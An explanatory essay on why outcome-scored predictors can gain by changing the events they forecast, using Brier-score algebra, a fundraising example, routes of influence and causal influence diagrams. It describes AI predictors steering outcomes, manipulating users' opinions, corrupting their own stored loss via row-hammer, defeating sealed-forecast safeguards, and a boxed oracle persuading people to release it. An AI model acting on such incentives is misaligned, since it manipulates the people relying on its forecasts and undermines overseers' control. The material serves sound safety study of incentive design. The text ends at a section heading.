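# Why predictors scored on outcomes can gain by changing the events they forecast

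## Why would a system rewarded for accuracy gain by changing what it predicts?

A predictor is any system or person that reports a forecast, usually a probability. Examples include weather services, election modellers, and language models that answer questions about next month's inflation. Many predictors are outcome-scored, meaning that someone waits for the event, compares the forecast with what happened, and pays, ranks or retrains the predictor based on the result. This seems to reward only knowing more about the world.

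Forecasts can also change the events they describe. When a newspaper reports that a bank will probably fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. A predictor has influence if it can affect the event, whether through its forecast or through something else it does. It can then score well either by learning to predict the event better or by making the event easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering in *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of machine-learning research on forecasts that alter their own targets. School algebra is enough to show why steering improves the score.

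### Scoring a probability

The usual score for yes-or-no events is the quadratic loss, or Brier loss, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. Code the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract the reported probability, and square the difference. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance loses (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time loses 0.25 every time, whatever the weather, so 0.25 is a handy mark for a forecast with no information in it. (To turn the loss into a reward, put a minus sign in front.)

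Squaring the gap between report and outcome makes the honest report the best one, whatever the forecaster believes. Suppose the forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. If the penalty is the plain gap, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42 and reporting 1 gives only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by rounding its beliefs to certainty. If the penalty is the squared gap, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while reporting 1 still gives 0.30.

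Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is highest when the predictor reports its true belief, provided the report does not affect the event. If every other report does strictly worse, the rule is strictly proper. The quadratic and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome, and developers use it, with the sign reversed, as the loss for training language models. The problems discussed below arise only when the report does affect the event.

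### Two parts of the loss

Let p be the report and q the probability of the event, given everything a perfectly informed forecaster could know beforehand. The event happens with probability q, costing (1 − p)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − q, costing p². The expected loss is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p².

Add and subtract q² on the right and it splits in two:

expected loss = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

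The term q(1 − q) is the event's own uncertainty. It is 0.25 for a fair coin, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, and 0 when the outcome is certain. The term (p − q)² is the error in the report. A perfect forecaster reduces this error to zero but still incurs the q(1 − q) penalty.

If the report has no effect on the event, q is just a number out in the world, and the only thing a predictor can do about its loss is to move p closer to q. With influence, q depends on p. Call the dependence f, so that a report of p leads to an event with probability f(p). The expected loss becomes

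f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²,

and now the report shows up in both terms. The predictor can shrink its error, or it can shrink the uncertainty by pushing the event towards a sure thing. It can also accept more of the one to get less of the other.

### A forecast that moves its own event

When donors join a fundraising drive because they expect it to succeed, a confident forecast can raise its chance of success. For example, if a predictor reports a probability p of success, the actual probability might be f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, which rises linearly from 10% for a report of 0 to 90% for a report of 1.

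An honest forecaster's report has to be correct after its own effect on the event, meaning that p = f(p). A forecast with this property is called a fixed point. Solving p = 0.1 + 0.8p gives only one, p = 0.5. If the forecaster announces 50%, the event happens half the time. The other reports fare as follows.

| Report p | Event's probability f(p) | Uncertainty | Error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
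| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.244 | 0.000 | 0.244 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.192 | 0.004 | 0.196 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.148 | 0.006 | 0.154 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

The honest report, 0.5, has the highest expected loss of any report. The expected loss is 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p², which peaks at p = 0.5, so the predictor minimizes its loss by reporting as far from 0.5 as possible. Reporting 1 gives an expected loss of 0.10. That report steers the event by raising its probability from 50% to 90%, and it is also overconfident, because it assigns certainty to an event that is only 90% likely. The predictor can't correct the overconfidence by reporting 0.9 instead, because that would lower the event's probability to 82% and raise the expected loss to 0.154.

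Reporting 0 does just as well, because the event then has a 10% chance and the loss is again 0.10. The score doesn't favour either future. If the event is a bank failure or a war, the difference between these futures is most of what people care about, but a tie-break unrelated to accuracy determines which one results.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering shows where the gain comes from. An honest report of 0.5 produces a world in which the event has an even chance, and the predictor's loss is 0.25. Judged against that same world, a report of 1 would have a loss of 0.50, so it is worse as learning. But reporting 1 also changes the world, and this steering lowers the loss by 0.40, to 0.10. The reduction from steering is larger than the 0.25 increase from the less accurate report, so the predictor gains overall.

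Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues explain the overshoot past the truth with a betting analogy in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*. A proper score works like a row of tickets on sale at rising prices, each paying $1 if the event happens, and the forecaster's report is the price at which it stops buying. A forecaster with no influence stops when the price reaches its own probability for the event. But if buying tickets makes the event more likely, the forecaster keeps buying past that point, because another ticket bought at a small loss raises the value of all the tickets it already holds. The price at which it stops then no longer matches its belief.

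Changing the scoring rule weakens this result but doesn't remove it. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for being certain and wrong, so the predictor would not report 1. Its best reports in the same example are about 0.96 and, by symmetry, about 0.04. The higher report makes the event roughly 87% likely, so the predictor still steers the outcome and overstates its chance by about nine percentage points.

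Real-world responses to a forecast need not follow a straight line either, so there may be several honest reports. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's forecast of a bank run affects the probability of the run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest, because publishing any of them makes the probability of a run match the forecast. Their expected quadratic losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so even a predictor that confined itself to honest reports would have a reason to avoid 60%. The lowest loss, 0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes it about 95% likely. The paper also proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is some pattern of influence under which the best-scoring report differs from the honest one, even when only one honest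 report exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves a related impossibility result for forecasts that are conditional on other variables.

### How much influence it takes

The forecast in the fundraising example has far more power over the outcome than most forecasts do. If we halve that power, so that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p, the fixed point is 1/3, with a loss of 0.222. Reporting 0 leaves the event a 20% chance, so the uncertainty falls to 0.16 while the error rises to 0.04, for a total loss of 0.200. The predictor does best by reporting that an event with a 20% chance is impossible, which reduces its loss by a tenth compared with reporting the fixed point.

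With less influence still, the gain from misreporting shrinks quickly. Under f(p) = 0.3 + 0.1p the honest report is again 1/3, but the best report is 0.3125, which improves the expected score by less than 0.0004. When influence is small, the gain falls roughly with its square, so a forecast with a quarter of the influence offers roughly a sixteenth of the gain. A single forecast on a question that few people follow probably has this much influence or far less. Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues grant that one yes-or-no answer may not change the world much, but add that the effect could compound over many answers, or over one answer that covers many possible outcomes. That seems right, so the size of the problem is an empirical question.

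In some cases, a predictor gains nothing by steering the outcome. When the honest report is exactly 0.5 and influence is weak, as with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, the predictor does best by reporting honestly, because the uncertainty term is flat near an even chance and a small push in either direction barely reduces it. The incentive to steer is strong mainly for forecasts that help themselves come true, and weaker for self-defeating ones. For example, a traffic service that announces an empty road sends drivers onto it. If f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, a confident report of 1 cuts the event's chance to 10% and brings an expected penalty of 0.90, so the predictor does best at its fixed point of 0.5.

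### Is steering a fault?

Some researchers count influencing events as a merit in a predictor. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a learning algorithm can always find forecasts that are calibrated despite their own influence, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Perdomo then builds a case in which such forecasts are useless. The event's probability equals the forecast plus one percentage point when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and the forecast minus one point when it is above 0.5. A forecaster that switches at random between 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 can pass any smooth test of calibration to within a tiny margin, but its average squared error is about 1/4, the same as that of someone who knows nothing. Reporting 0 or 1 gives an error of only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in this setting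 has to steer events as well as forecast them accurately.

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that people ask for a probability in order to act on it, and can't draw any useful conclusion from a report that may be far from the event's real chance. They therefore take fixed points, where the reported probability matches the event's chance once the report is made, as the standard of honesty. They add that a very capable system would ideally not consider influencing the world at all.

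The disagreement is partly about who chooses the loss function. Perdomo allows for losses that favour a particular outcome. If a health service defines its loss so that fewer heart attacks mean a lower loss, a predictor that changes events to reduce the loss is doing its job. But plain forecasting error doesn't measure which outcome is better, as the tie between reporting 0 and reporting 1 showed. A predictor that changes events to reduce this error chooses outcomes only because they are easy to predict.

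### Fulfilment, incentive and intention

People often confuse three claims: that a forecast made itself come true, that the predictor had an incentive to influence the outcome, and that the predictor intended to influence it.

A forecast can be self-fulfilling even if the forecaster has no incentive to make it so. A forecaster in the fundraising example who reports 0.5, and incurs the highest possible loss for it, has still made a forecast that holds true partly because donors read it. Influence can just as easily make a forecast wrong. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, a collection of cases on the forum LessWrong, includes a projection from the summer of 2014 that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. The number proved a gross overestimate, and later accounts credited it with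 helping to prompt the international response that prevented the worst. Under a quadratic loss, this influence would have greatly increased the forecasters' loss. The same collection presents it as plausible that overconfident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 kept some of her voters at home.

An incentive depends only on the scoring rule and how the event responds to the forecast. Anyone who knows that response, f, can work out the incentive on paper without knowing anything about the predictor. The table is therefore the same for a sign painted with "50%" as for a brilliant strategist. It shows which report would score best, but not whether any predictor will find it.

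A predictor intends to influence an event if it represents its own effect on the event and chooses its report because of that effect. A predictor can follow the incentive without intending to. Imagine a firm that tries out a hundred forecasting models on events like the fundraising drive, publishes all their forecasts on different drives, and keeps the ten models with the lowest losses. Those ten will tend to be overconfident, because their confidence influenced donors. None of them needs to contain any information about donors or about being read. Someone who inspected them for a plan would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that nobody had been influenced.

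### Where the worry came from

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, replied that at least one public forecast will come true as long as outcomes respond to forecasts without sudden jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the argument with a square that has the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal at a fixed point, where the forecast equals the outcome. Simon also saw that there may be several forecasts that would come true if published, so a pollster could publish one that comes true by causing the defeat of a candidate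 who would otherwise have won.

That literature asked whether a correct forecast exists. Work on AI safety developed the question of what a forecaster stands to gain. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examined the "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. The hope was that such a system would be easier to control than one that acts. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pointed out that even a perfectly boxed oracle can still affect the world through its answers. Their main fear was that a very capable oracle would persuade people to let it out. They also noted the more ordinary problem that an oracle which names the stock most likely to rise may prompt investors to bid it up, and they warned against questions whose answers can make an unlikely outcome likely. One of their remedies was the counterfactual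 oracle, a predictor scored only when its answer is kept from everyone.

The best-known version of this worry is *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story by Abram Demski, who researches the theory of AI agents. In the story, a company builds a machine to make accurate predictions, and its staff argue about what the machine will end up doing. One argument is that its answers will move stocks and votes, so it will get to choose which prophecies come true. A darker passage borrows George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face and suggests that the machine could bring about such a future without malice, because it would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". Demski does not endorse any of the characters' views.

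John_Maxwell (2019) doubted, in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, published the same autumn, that such a machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Its model of the world might well include an object called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, without the machine ever treating that object as itself. It would then forecast events as a bystander does, without searching for a report that changes them. Reporting 1 in the fundraising drive would still score better than reporting 0.5, so the objection concerns only whether a predictor would find that out. The firm with its hundred models shows one way steering can win without any machine recognising itself.

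Machine-learning researchers took up the subject soon afterwards. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name and addressed a practical problem. The data shift whenever a company deploys a new model, and engineers respond by repeatedly retraining on data that the previous model helped to produce.

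## By what routes can a predictor affect the event?

Repeated retraining is one way a forecast's effects can return to the predictor that made it. Those effects usually begin with people who read the forecast. But a predictor can also act through the questions it later receives, its other actions, its hardware, other predictors, and whatever records the outcome. A precaution against one route can leave the others open. The obvious precaution is a sealed forecast, which nobody sees or acts on until the outcome is known.

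### People who read the forecast

A forecast can affect the event through its readers, but only if a reader takes it seriously and can influence the event. The predictor doesn't need to know anything about itself, since the same number printed on a card would have the same effect. Sealing the forecast prevents this effect until someone opens it.

Mayli M. (2021), in *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, describes an invented patient, Chris, who is unconscious and whose brain tests predict a poor outcome. Doctors withdraw life support because of the prognosis, and Chris dies, even if further treatment would have brought a recovery. Such errors are hard to catch because withdrawing treatment removes the chance to see whether the patient would have recovered. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points to real systems in which predictions also affect outcomes,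 including predictions of illness severity that guide treatment and the property company Zillow's price estimates, which affect what houses sell for.

A forecast can sometimes affect an event by influencing a single reader. Days before the 2016 US election, the FBI director, James Comey, told Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that his assumption that Clinton would win was a factor in his decision, according to a New York Times article that Nuño Sempere quotes in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*. The published forecasts also favored Clinton, but Comey's admission doesn't show that he based his assumption on them.

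The best-known case in economics is the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for the fair price of an option (the right to buy or sell a share at a set price). *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) credits the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo with the standard demonstration that the model "made itself true" by changing how traders behaved. MacKenzie later separated three degrees of influence. People may use a model, the model may change what they do, or it may make the world resemble the model, and only this last degree produces a self-fulfilling forecast.

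*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives simple formulas for two kinds of response. In "drift", the event's probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. For example, the fundraising drive has an even chance of success before anyone forecasts it. The forecast p then gets a weight of 0.8, so the probability of success becomes 0.8p + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 + 0.8p. In "reversion", a confident forecast moves the probability back towards an even chance, as when supporters of a candidate who is forecast to win easily stay at home.

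Suppose a candidate would have a 90% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast. Under the paper's reversion formula, announcing 90% cuts the chance to about 64%, and the honest forecast, which matches the chance after publication, is about 78%. But a predictor scores best by reporting about 70%, which keeps enough supporters worried to make a win about 84% likely and lowers the expected loss from 0.173 to 0.156. So a predictor can gain by understating a favourite's chances as well as by overstating them.

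### The questions and data that come next

A forecast can make later forecasts easier without affecting the event it predicts. Steven Byrnes (2019), in *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions*, calls an environment interactive if the system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states. A language model trained on a fixed set of downloaded documents is not in such an environment, but it would be if its developers asked it to name a promising material for solar cells and then trained it on journal articles about whatever it named. If the articles on hematite were clear and those on pyrite were nonsense, answering "hematite" would lead to a lower loss afterwards.

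This route exists only if a person or script chooses later material based on the predictor's earlier answers. The predictor has a reason to skew an earlier answer only if later losses count towards how it chooses or learns that answer. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein note in *Underspecification of oracle AI* that the training data may not determine which total a predictor optimises across questions. A predictor that maximises total accuracy gains from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises total error gains from receiving no more questions. A forecast can also shift the average score by changing who uses the service.

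Closing this route requires hiding the answer not only from people but also from any software that would use it to fetch the next batch of data.

### Actions other than the forecast

A predictor that can send messages, trade or run programs can influence the event directly, even if its forecast is sealed, as long as it has enough access and time before the outcome. Hudson and Treutlein distinguish a predictor that tries to be accurate when it answers from one that tries to be accurate in hindsight. If both can act after answering, only the hindsight predictor has a reason to make its earlier forecast come true. Neither can change past events, so the two would score equally well when trained on historical data.

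The oldest real case in Sempere's collection is the permanent surname. States needed to estimate how many people they could tax or conscript, which was difficult where people's names changed with their age, their health or the people they were with. Officials therefore pressed people to adopt fixed family names, often against local resistance. The estimates improved partly because officials had made the population easier to count. These officials were not paid according to a scoring rule such as the Brier score, so the case shows that people reshape the world to make it predictable, but not that scoring rules lead them to do it. Traders who publish fake polls to move betting prices can use the same route, as can language models with access to tools.

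A predictor that plans actions to change the event must represent how those actions affect it. A predictor can also learn such actions by trial and error, without planning, if training rewards whatever behavior happened to precede a good score.

### The physical effects of computing

Any computation moves electric charge, and some of that activity has effects outside the computer. Byrnes imagines a system whose memory chips emit radio signals whenever it thinks about a certain kind of zebra, and whose later inputs change as a result. A more realistic possibility is row-hammer, a known hardware fault in which rapid access to one row of memory flips bits in the next row. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes (2021) considers a model that happens to corrupt the stored value of its own loss in this way.

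Whether training would reinforce that accident depends on how training measures improvement. Backpropagation, the usual method for neural networks, uses calculus to find how the intended loss formula changes with each of the model's adjustable numbers. Row-hammer isn't in the formula, so its effect doesn't enter the calculation, and later updates are as likely to remove the trick as to keep it. Trial and error uses the loss that the computer actually recorded, as does the cruder method of nudging each number, rerunning the model and checking whether the loss falls. Either method would keep the trick and refine it.

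These are thought experiments. A stray signal can't bring rain or swing an election, though it might alter a nearby register or sensor. But this route works even if the system gives no answer or nobody reads it, so withholding the forecast doesn't block it. As a remedy, Byrnes proposed in 2019 to train the system in an underground bunker, on encrypted data.

### Other predictors and later copies

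Even if nobody reads one predictor's forecast, people may read another's. Hudson and Treutlein suppose that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each build a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only on forecasts nobody has read, and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but accounts for the effect of people reading the other's.

If donors in the fundraising drive respond to the rival's forecast as they would to any other, a rival forecast of 0.9 leads the predictor to report 0.82. The rival then revises to 0.756. Each revision closes a fifth of the remaining gap to 0.5, so the two forecasts converge to that fixed point even though neither predictor accounts for its own influence.

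A hidden forecast can affect the event even if the oracles don't exchange forecasts. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that other systems may work out what a hidden answer would have been, and that people may read those systems' output. More ordinarily, impatient users may ask again in different words when an answer is hidden, get much the same answer and act on it.

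Later models can also learn from text about earlier ones. LessWrong's index of posts on *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* includes two from early 2025, titled *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* and *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. If they are right, a widely copied forecast that AI systems will cheat could help produce systems that do.

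### The measurement

A score compares the forecast with a recorded outcome, so a predictor can gain from a change in the record alone. Hubinger and colleagues retell an example in which a camera monitors a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, so the camera still shows the diamond in place. A predictor scored on the camera's images loses no points by forecasting that the diamond will be undisturbed. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* suggests that such cases might be detectable from a predictor's internal workings, which might differ when readings are coherent because someone designed them to be rather than because the world is coherent.

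A forecast can affect the recorded outcome without anyone tampering with the record. Suppose a shop stocks exactly as much milk as it expects to sell, but customers want twice that much. The shop sells only what it stocked, so the forecast matches the sales record even though it was half of actual demand. Sealing the forecast would prevent this error, because the shop would have to decide how much to order some other way, but it would not prevent deliberate tampering, such as covering a camera that records the outcome.

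People have exploited records that depend on forecasts. The forecasting site Metaculus hosts questions whose answers depend partly on its users' predictions, and a reply to Sempere's post mentions at least one case of manipulation. Sempere also cites ReplicationMarkets, a project on whether scientific findings would hold up in repeat studies. It paid survey participants early, based on an estimate it built from their own answers. In one round the organisers traced about a third of the surveys to a coordinated attack, though the damage was smaller than they had feared. A predictor may also gain if nobody records an outcome.

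### Does a system that only answers questions have only one route?

Hudson and Treutlein call other agents "necessary intermediaries for a prediction to influence the world". If that is right, operators of a question-answering system would only have to worry about whoever reads the answers.

It is nearly right that a predictor's answers can affect an event only through an agent who responds to them. A script that fetches articles about hematite in response to an answer is a counterexample, unless "agent" covers any machine that responds to an answer. But a predictor is also a running computer, and it can affect things without an answer or an agent, for example by flipping a bit in a neighbouring row of memory. Restricting a system to answers rules out messages, trades and programs, but leaves every other route at least partly open. Hubinger and colleagues list human reactions, other AIs'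 predictions and changes in the questions people ask, and say their list is incomplete.

Still, some routes matter much more than others in practice. Every real case above involves people, and most involve people reacting to a forecast they have seen. An operator with a limited budget should address that route first.

### Does the predictor have to know that it is the one predicting?

John_Maxwell's argument that a machine might model itself as just another object, and never look for self-fulfilling forecasts, closely resembled one in the discussion of Byrnes's 2019 post. Byrnes argued that a system could choose answers for their effects without being rewarded for doing so. To predict the next word well, it has to predict where the text is going; even the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word after. So it might compare whole continuations and pick the most plausible. If it has learned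 that confusing articles follow the word "pyrite", it rates that continuation as implausible and lowers the probability it gives to "pyrite". This requires only a learned link between a word and what comes after it.

A commenter called interstice replied that this is a mistake in probability. If "pyrite" always leads to pyrite articles, the strangeness of those articles is no evidence against "pyrite". A system with consistent probabilities wouldn't make the error. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its loss, also corrects each guess towards the text that appears, so a bizarre answer that made later text easy to predict would still count as a bad guess. Byrnes accepted the logic but doubted that practical systems would always follow it. A system that learns that a likely thing causes an unlikely one should raise its estimate of the effect, but it might lower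 its estimate of the cause instead. Abram Demski, who wrote the Predict-O-Matic story, remained unconvinced that training would reward strategic behaviour. By 2021 Byrnes expected the error to fade with training, as other reasoning errors do, so this mechanism looks weak.

Maxwell supplied better ones. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), he imagined a predictor whose model of the world includes a forecaster that is always right. The predictor drafts a story of the future, and if the forecast in the story would prevent itself from coming true, it revises the story until the forecast and the outcome agree. It need not identify that forecaster as itself. Maxwell conceded in the comments that the revisions might not converge, because fixing one part of a story can break another. His simpler case is a predictor that answers the same question every day, with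 its previous answer included in that day's news. In the fundraising drive, this produces the same series as the two oracles, which approaches 0.5.

But 0.5 is the worst-scoring report there, so these mechanisms can make a forecast come true without making it score well. They can also improve the score when there are several fixed points, as in the bank-run example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. Suppose a forecaster moves its number towards the observed frequency of runs, and depositors respond smoothly. Near 60%, a small change in the forecast shifts the frequency of runs even further in the same direction, so the forecaster drifts to 10% or 90%. Its expected loss falls from 0.24 to 0.09, although it has no concept of influence.

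A predictor that knows about itself can take a more direct route. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) gives a formal construction in which a learning machine advises a man called Bob. The machine combines a model of Bob's behaviour with a model of itself to build a prediction that leads Bob to do what it predicts. A predictor with the same kind of knowledge could work out that reporting 1 scores best in the fundraising drive. A predictor without it can still end up reporting 1, but only if something outside it selects for the score, such as the firm that keeps its ten best models out of a hundred.

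## How can a causal diagram show whether a predictor has a reason to control the outcome?

Designers rarely know how much a predictor's forecasts will change events before it is in use. But they know what the score depends on, because they chose it, and they can often list what a forecast might affect. A causal influence diagram shows this knowledge as a network of arrows. Designers can sometimes rule out an incentive to steer the event by following the arrows, without measuring anything.

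### Reading a diagram

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict what a machine-learning system would do if it pursued a given objective well.

A diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node, usually a square, stands for something the system chooses. A utility node, usually a diamond, stands for something that counts as its reward. Every other variable gets an ordinary node. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, so changing the first could change the second. Arrows into a decision node show what the system can observe when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

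In the fundraising example, the forecast is the decision, the outcome of the drive is an ordinary node and the score is the utility. One arrow runs from the forecast to the outcome, because donors read the forecast. The forecast and the outcome each have an arrow to the score, because the score compares them. If the forecaster can see last year's donations, they are another node, with an arrow to the forecast and probably one to the outcome.

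The arrows show which nodes affect which, but not how strongly. To get a full model, the designer gives each node except the decision a rule that sets its value from the nodes pointing into it and some randomness. In the fundraising drive, f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p is the rule for the outcome. The rule for the decision is called a policy, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected reward. Many models share the same diagram, so the drive's diagram is the same whether donors follow the forecast closely or barely notice it.

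### Control that would help, and control that is possible

A variable has positive value of control if the decision-maker could raise its best expected reward by also choosing how that variable is determined. A weather forecaster that believes there is a 70% chance of rain can't get its expected loss below 0.21. If the forecaster could also make it rain, it would report a probability of 1 and have no loss. Rain therefore has positive value of control, even though the forecaster can't make it rain.

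Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that value of control overstates what a system has reason to do. By that measure, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if no move could bring that about. They therefore defined a narrower "control incentive", which covers only variables that the decision can affect. The 2021 paper renamed it an "instrumental control incentive" because controlling the variable is a means of getting reward.

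The definition uses a thought experiment with two copies of the decision, which Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy alone would change the expected reward, the decision affects that reward through X.

To put this formally, let X(d) be the value that X would take if the decision were d. Leave the actual decision in place everywhere else, substitute X(d) for X, and call the resulting reward U(X(d)). Logicians call this a nested counterfactual, because the value substituted for X is itself the answer to a what-if question. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

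expected U(X(d)) ≠ expected U,

where both expectations take into account whatever the system observed before deciding. The 2021 definition leaves the words "some alternative decision" unstated. The 2020 paper spelled them out, as does *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a study of what it means for an AI system to intend something.

The fundraising drive meets this definition. Reporting 1 is optimal and has an expected loss of 0.10. If the report stays at 1 for scoring but donors behave as if they had read a forecast of 0, the drive has a 10% chance of success and the expected loss rises to 0.90. Reporting 0 is also optimal, and its expected loss rises from 0.10 to 0.90 if donors behave as if they had read a forecast of 1. Choosing between 0 and 1 at random is optimal too, whatever the odds, and its expected loss rises to 0.50 if donors behave as if they had read a forecast of 0.5. The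 loss therefore rises under every optimal policy, so the incentive is present.

### The path test

Working through these substitutions requires knowing f, but the diagram alone shows whether an instrumental control incentive on X is possible. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows one if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and on to a utility node.

One half of the proof shows that no incentive can exist without such a chain. If no chain leads from the decision to X, X(d) equals X whatever d is, so the substitution changes nothing. If no chain leads from X to the reward, the substitution may change X, but the reward stays the same. In both cases the two expectations are equal, for any policy and any numbers.

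The other half shows that whenever the chain exists, at least one model that fits the diagram has the incentive. Suppose every variable is 0 or 1, each node on the chain copies the one before it, and all other nodes are fixed at 0. The reward then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a reward of 1. If X is instead set to the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the nodes after it copy that 0 and the reward falls to 0. No test based on the arrows alone could therefore rule out more cases than this one does.

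If the diagram is right and no causal chain runs from the prediction through the outcome to the score, a designer can be sure that the predictor has no reason to control the outcome. If there is such a chain, the predictor may still have no reason to do so, but the designer has reason to look more closely.

The test for value of control is similar, except that the chain can start at X. The designer first deletes any arrow that carries useless information into the decision. Everitt and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing a weather forecast and noticing whether his newspaper has come. A chain of arrows leads from the newspaper through the sprinkler to the grass. But the newspaper's arrival doesn't help him judge how much water the grass needs, so the designer deletes the arrow from the newspaper to the decision. This breaks the chain,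 so controlling the newspaper has no value. Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather, but he can't affect it. He has an instrumental control incentive only on the grass, which he can affect through his sprinkler.

### Three diagrams of a predictor

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) drew diagrams of three versions of a question-answering system. Each diagram includes a question, an answer, a state of the world and a reward for accuracy. The answer is the system's decision, and an arrow from the question to the answer shows that the system can see the question.

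Their first diagram shows ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known correct answers, such as labeled photographs. Arrows run to the reward from both the system's answer and the state. No arrow runs from the answer to the state, because calling a cat a dog doesn't change the animal in the photograph. Since the system's answer can't affect the reward through the state, the system has no incentive to control the state.

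The second diagram adds an arrow from the answer to the state, which completes a chain from the answer through the state to the reward. Suppose someone asks the system to predict a share price and scores the answer after traders have acted on it. The system may predict that the share will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company goes bankrupt and the system gets full reward. The same diagram describes the fundraising drive.

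The third diagram, a twin network, represents a counterfactual oracle. It contains both the actual state, which the answer can still affect, and the state that would have resulted if nobody had read the answer. The reward depends on the answer and on this second state. The arrow from the answer to the actual state remains, but the chain breaks at a different point, because no arrow leads from the actual state to the reward.

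| Diagram | Does the answer affect the actual state? | Which state enters the reward? | Can there be an incentive to control the actual state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | No | Actual | No |
| Self-fulfilling prophecy | Yes | Actual | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle | Yes | The state if nobody had read the answer | No |

The twin network is useful because designers often can't stop people from responding to an answer, whereas they do choose how to score it. (Obtaining a score for a world in which nobody read the answer means hiding some answers.)

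In an example from outside forecasting, Everitt and colleagues (2021) consider a system that picks posts for a social media user and earns reward for clicks. The posts and the user's original opinions affect the user's later opinions. The posts and those later opinions then affect the clicks. A causal path runs from the posts through the later opinions to the reward, so the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions. For instance, it might stir up strong emotions because emotional people click more predictably.

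Their remedy changes the reward but keeps the arrow from posts to opinions. The system earns reward for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. It still has a reason to choose posts that this user would like, but changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward. The separate model must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user, so the paper suggests training it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered on its own.

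*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) bases the reward on the clicks that the user would give after seeing only inert posts, which leave opinions unchanged. Nobody can observe those clicks, because the user has seen the actual posts. Carey cites work that infers them from gradual shifts in users' behaviour, though only under additional assumptions. Finding a measurable quantity for the new node can be harder than redrawing the diagram.

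### An unbroken chain need not mean an incentive to misreport

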